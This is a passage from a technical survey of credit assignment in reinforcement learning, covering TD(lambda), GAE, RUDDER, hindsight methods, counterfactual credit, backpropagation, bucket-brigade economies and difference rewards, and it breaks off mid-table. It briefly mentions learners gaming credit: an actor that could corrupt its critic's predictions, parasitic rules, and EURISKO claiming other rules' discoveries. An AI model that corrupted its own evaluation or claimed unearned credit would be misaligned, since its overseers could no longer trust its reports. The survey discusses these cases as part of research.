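With $\lambda = 0.5$, the traces at the end of the first walk are 1 for F, 0.5 for E and 0.25 for D. The final error of 0.5 therefore raises F to 0.75, E to 0.625 and D to 0.5625. With $\lambda = 0$, only F changes. With $\lambda = 1$, all three rise to 0.75, as they do when the learner waits for the result. Sutton proved that, for linear predictions, these last two methods make exactly the same changes if the learner applies its updates at the end of each sequence. The traces still save memory, because the learner doesn't have to store the whole sequence.

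When Sutton's learner went through each training set only once, the best $\lambda$ was about 0.3. With $\lambda = 0$, value spread back to earlier states too slowly. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gave the worst predictions, even with the best step size for that setting.

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon showed in the early 1990s that such methods could work on a much larger problem. It combined a TD algorithm with a neural network that predicted results, and learned by playing against itself. Barto estimates that there were about $10^{20}$ backgammon positions in its representation, and that a single pass through them would have taken the computers of the time over 1,000 years. TD-Gammon needed more than a million games to play nearly as well as the strongest grandmasters. Its learning concentrated on positions that came up in play, and the network generalised from these to similar ones.

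Schulman and colleagues applied the same idea to training a policy. To estimate the advantage of an action, a learner can add up the rewards for the next $k$ steps and use its value function for everything after that:

$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_t = \left(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{\,i}\, r_{t+i}\right) + \gamma^{\,k}\, V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

A small $k$ relies mostly on the prediction, and a large $k$ mostly on what actually happened. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) averages over every $k$, with weights proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

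$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, this is just the TD error. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the whole return minus $V(s_t)$, which is REINFORCE with a baseline that changes with the situation.

The choice of $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. Variance is noise that averages out over more episodes, while bias is error that remains no matter how many episodes the learner collects. Suppose the value function is correct, there is no discounting, and each TD error has variance $\sigma^2$. The errors are then uncorrelated, and the variance of the estimate is about $\sigma^2/(1-\lambda^2)$ in a long episode. That is $\sigma^2$ at $\lambda = 0$ and about $10\sigma^2$ at $\lambda = 0.95$. At $\lambda = 1$ with 1,000 steps left, the variance is $1{,}000\sigma^2$.

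If the value function is wrong, a low $\lambda$ is risky. Suppose a typical move changes the chance of winning by one percentage point, but the critic's predictions are off by five points in ways that differ from one position to the next. A single TD error will then mostly reflect the critic's mistakes, and more episodes won't help unless the critic improves. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than variance because it can cause the policy to converge to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

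They tested the method on simulated robots. A two-legged robot with ten powered joints learned a fast, stable run from the equivalent of about six days of practice. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best for this task, and using a single step ($\lambda = 0$) worked poorly. For learning to stand up, $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ did about equally well. These values are much higher than the 0.3 that suited the random walk, probably because a neural network that evaluates a robot's posture makes errors that a table of five numbers does not.

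### What discounting assumes

The discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces noise, but it requires a stronger assumption than $\lambda$. With a correct value function, a low $\lambda$ introduces no error, because the value of the next situation already includes the action's later consequences. A discount removes distant consequences from the value itself. Schulman and colleagues explain that using $\gamma < 1$ in a task where all rewards really count equally amounts to ignoring effects that arrive much later than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps after an action. This causes little error only if the action's effects have mostly faded by then.

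For the running robot, the best values of $\gamma$ were between 0.99 and 0.995, which correspond to 100 to 200 steps, or one to two seconds. This is reasonable for keeping one's balance, but much less so for an investment. Suppose an action brings a reward of −1 now and a reward of 10 after 500 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later reward is worth only about 0.07 at the time of the action, so even a learner that estimated every value perfectly would learn to avoid the action. Discounting also removes the benefits of learning how to learn, which Minsky said had a long delay.

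Samuel's program shows why designers use discounts anyway. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play leads to a win, so a version of the program that had memorised such positions had no basis for choosing a move that made progress over one that wasted time. Samuel had the program reduce the score slightly for each move of look-ahead so that it would choose the quicker win. He wrote that several early attempts at learning had failed because they did not properly account for this sense of direction.

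### Where prediction goes wrong

Learning predictions from other predictions can make errors grow. Suppose a single weight $w$ determines the predicted values of two situations, $w$ for the first and $2w$ for the second. The first always leads to the second, after which the episode ends, and there is no reward at any point. The correct weight is therefore zero. But if $w = 1$ and the discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$, the step from the first situation to the second gives an error of $0.99 \times 2 - 1 = 0.98$. The learner raises $w$, which raises the target more than the prediction, and if it trains only on this step, $w$ grows without limit. Training equally often on the second situation would prevent this, because each of those updates lowers $w$ about four times as much as an update on the first raises it.

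The risk of divergence is greatest when predictions for different states share weights and the learner trains on some steps but skips many of the steps that follow them. Sutton's convergence proof for TD(0) avoids both problems because it assumes linear predictions whose weights can set each state's value independently, and a learner that trains on complete sequences.

Samuel ran into a related instability. At first, his program saved a position's score, changed its weights, and then compared the saved score with a new one. The difference, delta, therefore partly measured the program's own adjustments, and the weights oscillated until he had the program recalculate the saved score after each change. A critic can also fit its training data too closely. Schulman and colleagues point out that if the critic fit the latest episodes so well that every TD error was zero, the policy would have nothing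 to learn from, so they updated the policy before the critic. Similar questions arise about the accuracy of learned critics for language models.

Minsky warned that the values of a learner that rewards itself might drift. If signals associated with reward could make earlier signals rewarding too, the learner might handle long chains of subproblems. But this would also create a positive feedback loop, which he thought would be profoundly difficult to stabilise.

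Temporal-difference learning removes one source of this trouble by crediting changes in a prediction rather than its level. A program that got a bonus every time it reached a promising position could collect the bonus repeatedly by moving back and forth. If it instead gets credit for the rise in its prediction, it loses that credit when it moves away, so without discounting the total credit for a round trip is zero. Schulman and colleagues use a more general result: adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the situation, leaves the advantage of every action unchanged. This protects the learner's goals even if $\Phi$ is a bad prediction, but only if the learner also counts all the later changes in $\Phi$. A low $\lambda$ gives those later changes little weight, so a wrong value function can still mislead the learner.

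Prediction also fails when the learner cannot tell two situations apart. Sutton modified his game example so that the bad position usually loses but always wins when the player reaches it from the unfamiliar position. TD(0) would still rate the unfamiliar position as bad, whereas waiting for the game's result would rate it correctly. The robot that needs a key to open a distant door has the same problem if its camera doesn't show whether it is carrying the key. Every corridor then has the same predicted value with or without the key, so picking up the key earns no immediate credit and the reward at the door is unexpected. The usual remedy is to give the learner a memory. Pignatelli and colleagues define policies for such tasks in terms of the history of observations and actions, rather than the latest observation alone.

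Even when every situation is recognisable and the predictions are stable, value can take a long time to spread back over a long delay. Suppose a task always takes the same 100 steps and ends in a reward of 1, all predictions start at zero, and $\alpha = 0.1$. With TD(0), the first state's prediction stays at zero until the hundredth success and takes about 1,000 successes to reach half the correct value. Eligibility traces help, but with $\lambda = 0.95$ only about 0.6% of the final error reaches the first state in any one episode. A $\lambda$ closer to 1 would carry back more of that error, but also more of the noise from the steps in between.

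Sutton noted that a learner could avoid the delay by storing the episode and updating its states from last to first. But it would again have to wait for the episode to end, losing the convenience of learning at every step. RUDDER, a 2018 method, also starts from the finished episode, but it is designed to move the reward directly to the steps that caused it.

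## Working back from the outcome to its causes

Once an episode ends, the learner knows the result and has a record of what led to it. It can then search that record for the decisions that mattered, however early they came.

### Sharing out the return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, treated this search as pattern recognition. Their learner saves completed episodes, particularly those with surprising results, and trains an LSTM on them. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and can store information for later. After every step, the network predicts the return of the whole episode from everything that has happened so far. The learner then replaces the reward at the end with a payment for each step, equal to the change in the prediction:

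$$c_t = g(\tau_{0:t}) - g(\tau_{0:t-1})$$

Here $\tau_{0:t}$ is the trajectory up to step $t$, and $g$ is the network's prediction. A final correction accounts for any remaining prediction error, so the rewards assigned to each step still add up to the real return.

Suppose a robot starts each 100-step episode next to a key and picks it up half of the time. It then wanders around, and 60% of the time it ends up at a door, whether or not it has the key. Opening the door with the key earns a reward of 1. If nothing along the way hints at where the robot will end up, an accurate network makes these predictions:

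| Episode | Start | After the key decision | End | Payment for the key decision | Payment for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes key, reaches door | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Takes key, misses door | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Leaves key | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The 98 steps in between get no credit, because the prediction does not change. Picking up the key gets a credit of 0.3 even if the robot then misses the door, whereas plain REINFORCE would give it 1 in some episodes and 0 in others.

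With no discounting and no reward before the end, this formula is the same as the TD error. But a TD learner adjusts each prediction towards the next one, while RUDDER's network trains directly on the final return, so a success at step 100 can immediately change the prediction at step 1. The network also keeps information from earlier in the episode, which helps if the camera doesn't show whether the robot is carrying the key.

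Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing the return in this way does not change which policies are best, even if the network predicts badly. They also proved that the delay disappears if each redistributed reward equals, on average, the change in the true expected return from one step to the next. At every point in the episode, the expected sum of later redistributed rewards is then zero. In the example, once the robot has the key, the redistributed reward at the last step is 0.4 with probability 0.6 and −0.6 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero. The learner can therefore compare actions by averaging their immediate redistributed rewards, however late the original reward arrives.

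Another of their theorems concerns how slowly value spreads in temporal-difference learning when all predictions start at zero and the only reward comes at the end. The first update to a situation $i$ steps before the end is only $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward, which is $10^{-11}$ times the reward for ten steps and $\alpha = 0.1$. They concluded that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay, but the theorem doesn't establish this because it covers only the first update. Later updates are much larger, so the 100-step chain described earlier needed far fewer successes than an exponential rule would suggest.

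Their experiments also show slower growth than that. In one task, the learner chooses between two options and then drifts at random through a series of states. Each state adds to or subtracts from a total that the learner receives only at the end. One option has a higher average total, but the random drift obscures this. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed, averaged over 100 runs. Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that learns a value for each action, used eligibility traces here.

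| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Waiting for the result | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER needed about the same number of episodes at every delay. When the delay was 3.5 times as long, the other two methods needed about 4.6 and 5.8 times as many episodes, a large but not exponential increase.

The results on 52 Atari video games were less clear. The researchers compared PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, with and without RUDDER. Adding RUDDER led to faster learning on 32 games and a higher final score on 29, not far from the 26 expected by chance. The gains were considerable on four games that the researchers had picked for their long reward delays. In one of these, Bowling, the score arrives only at the end of an episode, and RUDDER moved reward to the actions that steered the ball.

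The network can also predict the return well without finding its causes. If the last image shows the robot at the door with the key in its hand, the network can predict success from that image alone, without detecting when the robot picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the changes between successive steps. They acknowledged that RUDDER can still produce spurious rewards, that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and that training one may not be worthwhile when rewards come quickly.

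*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler approach, which fits a reward to every combination of situation and action so that the rewards in each episode add up to its score. This resembles solving 100 equations for 100 unknown contributions, with each episode supplying one equation. But in the example of the robot and the key, no such rewards fit the scores unless the situation at the door includes whether the robot has the key. If it does, the method can assign all the credit to the last step.

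### How likely was the action, given the result?

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compared how likely an action was before the result with how likely it looks afterwards. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $h(a \mid s, y)$ be the probability that it chose $a$, given that it later reached situation $y$. By Bayes' rule,

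$$h(a \mid s, y) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(y \mid s, a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

and dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s, a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

The ratio therefore measures how much more likely the action made the result, compared with following the policy as usual. It is 1 if the action was irrelevant, above 1 if it helped and below 1 if it got in the way. The method subtracts 1 from the ratio and uses this as the weight for each later reward:

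$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) - \bar r(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \geq 1} \gamma^k \left(\frac{h(a \mid s, s_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right) r_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, $\bar r(s)$ is the policy's average immediate reward in situation $s$, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ covers all episodes that pass through $s$, whichever action the policy took there.

In the key example, the robot picks up the key half of the time, but it always has the key when it opens the door. The ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$, so the weight is $+1$. The door opens in 30% of all episodes, so the advantage of picking up the key is 0.3. Leaving the key has a ratio of 0, a weight of $-1$ and an advantage of $-0.3$. A single successful episode therefore also provides evidence about the action the robot didn't take. If the robot also circled a table equally often in successes and failures, the ratio for circling would be 1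 and the weight would be 0, so the reward wouldn't affect the advantage of circling. The weight depends on time only through the discount factor.

The learner isn't given $h$, but can estimate it by training a network to predict the action from the earlier and later situations. The recorded actions serve as labels, so this is ordinary supervised learning.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed a version that uses only the return $Z$ and multiplies it by $1 - \pi/h$. For picking up the key, the weight in successful episodes is $1 - 0.5/1 = 0.5$, and 60% of episodes with the key succeed, so the estimated advantage is again 0.3. But leaving the key always gives a return of zero, so its estimated advantage is zero instead of −0.3. The theorem behind this version assumes that every action could have led to every possible return, which is false here. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans,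 Schug and colleagues, 2023) reported that this bias occurs in many relevant environments.

They also found a fault in the version that uses later situations. Suppose the robot finds apples on its way, equally often with or without the key, and each apple earns a reward. If the robot can see what it is carrying, every later situation includes whether it picked up the key. The ratio is therefore 2 at every apple, and picking up the key gets credit for apples it did nothing to produce. In episodes without the key, picking it up gets equal blame. These errors cancel on average but add noise. Meulemans and colleagues proved that if every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, hindsight credit assignment becomes identical to REINFORCE.

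Their method, *counterfactual contribution analysis* (COCOA), avoids this by conditioning on the reward instead of the whole situation. Finding an apple doesn't change the 0.5 probability that the robot picked up the key, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0. Finding the treasure behind the door still gives a ratio of 2.

One test of COCOA used a track where the key came first, the door came 100 steps later, and apples of varying value lay in between. With exact weights calculated from full knowledge of the environment, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while hindsight credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also needed the fewest episodes to learn when neural networks had to estimate the weights. As the distance to the door grew, the other methods' signals weakened relative to the noise, but COCOA's remained strong.

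The researchers designed this task to isolate the problem. COCOA also has a weakness. When one kind of apple was worth exactly as much as the treasure, the basic method could no longer tell the two rewards apart and did noticeably worse. A second version, which learned features of the rewarding objects, handled this change. But if every situation has a unique reward, the reward carries as much information about earlier actions as the situation does, and the original fault can return.

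### Credit as a difference between two futures

Pignatelli and colleagues found broad informal agreement that credit measures an action's influence on an outcome, but no settled mathematical definition. A causal definition makes the idea precise. Return to the situation just before a decision, continue once with the actual action and once with an alternative, and compare the average results. In notation adapted from *From Reasoning to Agentic*, the credit is

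$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a, \rho] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a', \rho]$$

where $R$ is the result, $z$ is the complete situation, including anything hidden from the learner, $a$ is the actual action and $a'$ is the alternative. The symbol $\rho$ covers everything about the continuation: who makes the later decisions, how long they go on, how someone scores the result and how chance enters.

Credit in this sense has no value until someone states the alternative. Suppose that a spare key lies next to the first one:

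| Alternative to picking up the key | Success with the key | Success with the alternative | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without any key | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Do what the policy usually does | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pick up the spare key | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

All three answers are correct. The middle one is the advantage, which suits policy gradient methods because it tells the learner whether to choose the action more or less often than it does now. (The 0.3 assumes that the policy never takes the spare.)

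Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, showed the same effect along a whole path. In their small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which took 13 steps. When they measured credit against an agent that acts at random, nearly every step received a similar amount, because each one had to be right. When they measured it against an agent that heads for the goal by the shortest path but ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost nothing, since that agent would have taken them anyway. The credit went to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the other agent would have got wrong.

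How play continues after a move can change the sign of the move's credit. In the earlier sacrifice example, the credit for sacrificing a piece is −0.2 when the beginner plays on (30% wins instead of 50%). If a player who always attacks takes over after the sacrifice, the credit for the same move is +0.4 (90% instead of 50%).

This definition also separates skill from luck. Li and colleagues built a task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. In the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets a reward. In the luck branch, a coin flip decides, so the last action should get no credit for a win. Of the methods they compared, only the ordinary advantage and their own method gave it none. RUDDER's prediction, for instance, jumps when the coin lands, so RUDDER credits the action at that step.

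One method reruns an episode with some of its actions changed and divides the credit using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. It reuses the recorded random events for as long as the rerun matches the original, which can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an action adds 1 to the score, while chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each run. If the noise is independent, the difference between a run with the action and a run without it has a variance of $9 + 9 = 18$, and it takes about 72 pairs of runs before the effect is twice the standard error. If both runs share the same random events and the action doesn't affect them, one pair is enough.

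In a 100-step version of the task, several older methods did as well as this one or better when there was no added noise. With a noise level of 3, this method beat all of them. In a second task, it needed the fewest episodes, but it used 16 reruns per episode and so did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

### When records are not enough

*From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that if a learner restores everything that matters about the situation, tries both actions and continues in the same way after each, the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the credit, $\Delta$. Using the same random draws in both runs can reduce the noise without changing what the estimate measures.

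A record of past episodes can't always replace such an experiment. The paper's second result gives a case in which an unlimited number of records would not even show whether an action helps or harms. The case is abstract, but a server makes it concrete. An agent restarts the server when a status light is on and leaves it alone when the light is off. The light is on half of the time. The log records the agent's action and the result but not the light, and every result is a success. Here are two worlds that would produce exactly this log, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

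| Light | What the log shows | World A: restart / leave | World B: restart / leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restart, success | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Off | Leave, success | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Average | | 1 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 |

In world A, the light means that the server has frozen and only a restart can fix it, so restarting has an average effect of $+\tfrac{1}{2}$. In world B, the server never freezes, but when the light is off it is running a backup that a restart would ruin, so the average effect is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The worlds differ only in what would have happened if the agent had responded to the light in the opposite way, which it never did. No method of analysis can therefore tell them apart from the log alone, however long it is.

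Records are enough to determine an action's effect if the recorded situation includes everything that influenced both the action and the result, and if the agent sometimes takes each action in that situation. If the log included the light and the agent occasionally ignored it, the worlds would soon produce different records.

Reinforcement learning often meets these conditions by design. A policy usually chooses at random among its actions, with probabilities that depend only on what it has observed. If the record contains those observations, nothing hidden can have influenced both the choice and the result. This is why REINFORCE can learn from single episodes without restoring an earlier state, and why hindsight credit assignment and COCOA can estimate average effects from records. Hidden influences are a greater danger in logs of other people's decisions, or when a judge sees only part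 of what the policy saw. Even good records show only an action's average effect, not what would have happened in a particular episode.

### Which pasts a learner can run again

Replaying from an earlier decision is easiest in games. A checkers program can set up the position before move 23, try another move and play on, any number of times. A program that works on code can do nearly the same if it runs in a sandbox whose files, databases and random seeds the trainer can restore. Some code still gives different results from run to run, for example because two processes don't always finish in the same order.

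When a language model solves a maths problem, the situation is mostly the text so far, and the model can write any number of new continuations from it. But feeding the text back in does not exactly restore the model's internal state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much they vary on their own, since a difference between two actions that is smaller than this variation would mean little.

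Even where reruns are possible, testing every decision can take a lot of computation. In a 100-step episode, an average of about 50 steps remain after each decision, so rerunning the rest of the episode ten times from every decision takes about $100 \times 10 \times 50 = 50{,}000$ steps, 500 times the length of the episode. This may be practical for checkers, but not for an agent that has to run a long set of software tests at every step.

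An agent that works on the live web usually can't rerun its past. Pages change, outside services fail or limit the number of requests, and a user who has already read one message cannot respond to another as if for the first time. The trainer can build a copy of a website and restore it to an earlier state, but the credit is then correct only for the copy. Some hindsight methods for language-model agents instead have a model predict how a rerun would have gone. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, such predictions can be useful for training, but only a comparison with real reruns or suitable records can establish whether they are right.

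## Dividing credit among the parts of a system

After a learning system has identified which move won a game, it still has to assign credit to the weights that produced the move. In a neural network this takes little computation, because the network is one long formula and calculus gives the effect of every weight on the output.

### Backpropagation

Take a network with only two weights. An input $x$ passes through them in turn:

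$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h$$

With $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, the middle value $h$ is 2 and the output $y$ is 6. If the correct output is 10, a common measure of the error is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-10)^2$, which is 8 here. *Backpropagation* works out how $E$ depends on each weight by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y} = y - 10 = -4$$

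$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\,h = -8, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\,w_2 = -12$$

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial h}\,x = -12$$

Raising $w_1$ by 0.01 should therefore reduce the error by about 0.12, and raising $w_2$ by the same amount should reduce it by about 0.08. Recalculating the output confirms both figures.

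The calculation for $w_1$ reuses numbers already calculated nearer the output. The same reuse happens layer by layer in a large network, so one backward pass gives the derivatives for all the weights and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Nudging the weights one at a time would take a billion runs for a network with a billion weights. Minsky's jittering device had the same problem. For small changes inside such a network, backpropagation essentially solves structural credit assignment, as long as something supplies an error at the output.

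Backpropagation is a poor guide to large changes, because each derivative holds only near the current weights and assumes that the other weight stays fixed. If we move both weights by 0.1 times their derivatives, in the direction that reduces error, the output becomes 12.16 and the error falls to 2.3. If we move them twice as far, the output jumps to 20.24 and the error rises to 52. Networks therefore learn in small steps. But small steps can miss an improvement that needs two changes at once. If both weights are zero, both derivatives are zero, so backpropagation changes neither weight, even though setting them to 2 and 5 would remove the error. The beginner who gave up sacrificing pieces had a similar problem, because the sacrifice was only worth making together with an attack.

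### Where the gradient stops

Backpropagation needs every step between a weight and the result to be a known formula whose output changes smoothly, and many steps aren't. A line of code that deletes a file if a score exceeds 0.5 does the same thing at 0.3 as at 0.31, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it has none. A language model that calls a search engine has to choose between distinct queries, and the search engine returns results without any measure of how they would have changed if the query had been slightly different. There is also no known formula for how an opponent or a customer will respond.

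One way around this is to learn a formula for the missing part. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes a controller network that acts and a model network that predicts what the controller will sense next, including signals of "pain". Backpropagation can then run from the predicted pain through the model to the controller's weights. Errors in the model cause errors in the gradients. Schmidhuber didn't think this was serious as long as the model kept improving, but he saw that the controller might settle on the same silly actions, which would prevent the model from learning what other actions do.

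Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that a learner can assign credit only with the help of a model or a strong assumption about the environment. A learner that makes predictions can correct them by comparing them with what happened. But a learner that acts doesn't see what reward it would have got by acting differently, so it can't tell from a reward of 100 whether to do more or less of the same. A company's managers can trace poor profits to weak sales, and weak sales to a faulty product, only because they already understand the business. Demski counted the critic in an actor-critic system as a model in this loose sense, since it learns to predict the return.

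This struck him as circular, because a good model is a large part of what an intelligent system has to learn. It also seemed to split the learner into a part that acts and a part that predicts. The acting part learns from the predictions, so it must not be free to alter them, or it could corrupt them to make its own actions look good.

A commenter named Rohin objected that REINFORCE works without any of this. It treats the world as a black box, and in his view a critic only reduces the number of samples it needs. Demski answered that REINFORCE has a crude model built into its episode boundaries, because it credits an episode's actions only with that episode's rewards. This works for checkers, but an animal's life doesn't divide into unrelated games, and a learner that treated its whole life as one episode would never update.

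Rohin then proposed a version without episodes, in which every reward credits all earlier actions, with less credit for older ones. Demski first called this a fixed and rather bad model of which actions cause which rewards. He later changed his mind, reasoning that undeserved rewards and punishments should average out, like the credit for the lucky socks, and that the decreasing weights then just discount distant rewards. He eventually called REINFORCE a "plausible counterexample", though he suspected that it might still need an environment that keeps returning to similar situations.

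If this is right, a learner can do without a model when it can repeat a decision enough times. When a decision comes up only once, such as whether to start a particular company, the learner has no repetitions to average over and needs a model to estimate what the alternative would have brought.

### The bucket brigade

John Holland faced the same gap in his *classifier systems*, which date from the 1970s and consist entirely of discrete if-then rules that react to messages from the environment and from one another. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a method that gives each rule a strength and assigns credit by transferring strength between rules. When the current messages satisfy a rule's condition, the rule bids a fraction of its strength for the right to act, and rules with more specific conditions bid more. The highest bidders act, and their bids go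 to the rules whose messages satisfied their conditions. If a reward arrives, the rules active at that moment share it. A rule gains strength only if it receives more from later rules and rewards than it passes to earlier rules. Strength passes only between rules that directly follow one another, so no part of the system has to store the whole sequence.

Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, analysed a simplified version in which one rule acts at a time and every rule bids the same fraction $b$ of its strength $S$. After each use, a rule's strength becomes

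$$S_i \leftarrow S_i - b\,S_i + b\,S_{i+1}$$

where $S_{i+1}$ is the strength of the next rule. For the last rule, the reward takes the place of $S_{i+1}$. Suppose that rule A fetches a key, rule B unlocks a door and rule C takes a treasure worth 500. All strengths start at 100, and $b = 0.1$. In the first episode each rule pays 10. A and B get 10 back from the rules that follow them, while C receives 50 and ends up with 140. In the second episode C can bid 14, so B makes a profit of 4.

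| After episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 20 | 229 | 343 | 451 |
| 50 | 455 | 486 | 498 |

All three strengths approach 500. The update has the same form as TD(0) but applies to rules instead of situations, and Grefenstette noted that the two are closely related.

The bucket brigade is also slow, like TD(0). Holland estimated that credit needs about $n$ repetitions to reach a rule $n$ steps before the reward. His remedy was a "bridging" rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as going home. Because the bridging rule is active when the reward arrives, it can pass more credit to the rule that started the plan the next time the plan begins. But the system first has to find such a rule. In a task with eight decisions per episode, Grefenstette's bucket brigade earned an average of 468 out of a possible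 1,000, compared with 250 for random choices. A simpler scheme that credited every rule in the episode directly from the final reward earned 632. Grefenstette cautioned that both results depended on settings that nobody yet knew how to tune.

A smaller example of his shows a different fault. One rule led to a reward of 1,000 from one situation and to nothing from another. Its strength reflected a mixture of the two, and it passed the same amount back to whichever rule came before it. A rule that always led to the worthless situation therefore reached a strength of 644, while a competing rule that reliably led to a reward of 300 stayed at 300, so the system kept choosing the first rule.

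Another problem was parasitic rules, which send the message that activates a useful rule and collect its payment without doing the work that makes the useful rule succeed. Holland argued that such rules go broke, because the useful rule often can't act without that work, and the parasite has then paid its own bid for nothing. However, he set aside the case in which the parasite acts at the same time as the rule that does the work. The two then split the payment, so the parasite can survive without contributing. According to Demski, this problem proved hard to solve and helped to split the field. One camp stopped crediting individual rules and instead evolved whole rule sets, keeping or discarding each set as a unit.

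Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blamed shared rewards. If many rules are active when a reward arrives, a rule can profit just by being active, even if it does harm. They listed Lenat's EURISKO among the systems with no protection against this; one of its rules claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. In their own system, Hayek, small programs bid for ownership of the whole world. The winner pays the previous owner, acts alone, and keeps any reward until it sells the world to the next winner. Programs can't create money by trading with each other, so in principle a newcomer that deals only with sensible traders can get rich only by increasing what the system earns from outside.

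Hayek learned to copy stacks of coloured blocks up to 200 high, with a reward only for a complete copy. The rival methods tested managed at most eight blocks, on an easier version of the task. A control experiment supports the diagnosis more directly. When the winner was chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, and everything else stayed the same, the system never got beyond six blocks.

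Qi, Su and colleagues revived these auctions in *Economy of Minds* (2026) for agents that share one language model but have different instructions. Before training, agents with restricted roles and short answers scored 15.9% on a set of competition maths problems. After training, the average run reached 43.9%, below the 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent, though the best run reached 57.0%. On financial research questions, removing the auctions lowered average accuracy from 52.5% to 48.0%, while removing the step that replaces bankrupt agents with revised ones lowered it to 26.0%. Much of the benefit on these questions seems to come from rewriting the agents that fail.

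### Difference rewards

A programmer and two testers work as a team. The programmer alone scores 40 points, the programmer with at least one tester scores 100, and the testers without the programmer score nothing. If all three receive the team's score of 100, none of them can tell how much they contributed. A *difference reward* instead compares the team's score with what it would have been without one member's contribution:

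$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{all except } i)$$

The programmer gets $100 - 0 = 100$, and each tester gets $100 - 100 = 0$. The second term doesn't depend on what member $i$ does, so any action by $i$ that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's score by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise that everyone else's choices would add to $D_i$.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, measured how much difference rewards help. In their simulation, 168 agents each chose one night a week to visit a bar, and each night was best with six visitors. When every agent received the total reward for all seven nights, the group took 6,500 weeks to find the best arrangement, more than 30 times as long as with difference rewards. When only one night counted toward the total, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long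 as with difference rewards.

Dividing each night's reward equally among the agents who attended worked worst. With 168 agents and seven nights, the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Under equal division, an agent on the crowded night gains by moving to a better one, even though the move lowers the total reward. Eventually the agents spread out evenly and overcrowd every night. Under difference rewards, the same move slightly lowers the agent's own reward, so it stays where it is.

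Difference rewards took little computation here because a formula gave the result of leaving an agent out. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that they usually require a simulator and an extra run for each agent, and that someone has to choose the default action that replaces the real one. Their method, COMA, trains a critic to predict the return from the actions of the whole team. It then compares the predicted return for an agent's action with the average over the actions that agent's policy might have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. The difference is again an advantage, computed separately for each agent. COMA did better than other actor-critic methods at controlling groups of units in the video game StarCraft, but errors in the critic's predictions carry over into the credit it assigns.

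### Shapley values

The testers' difference rewards of zero are correct as advice to each of them alone, since the team can spare either one. But it can't spare both. If both respond by doing nothing, the score falls to 40. The zeros also make a poor basis for sharing out a bonus. The *Shapley value* deals with this by imagining that the members join one at a time, crediting each with the change in score when they join, and averaging over every possible order:

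| Order of joining | Programmer | Tester 1 | Tester 2 |
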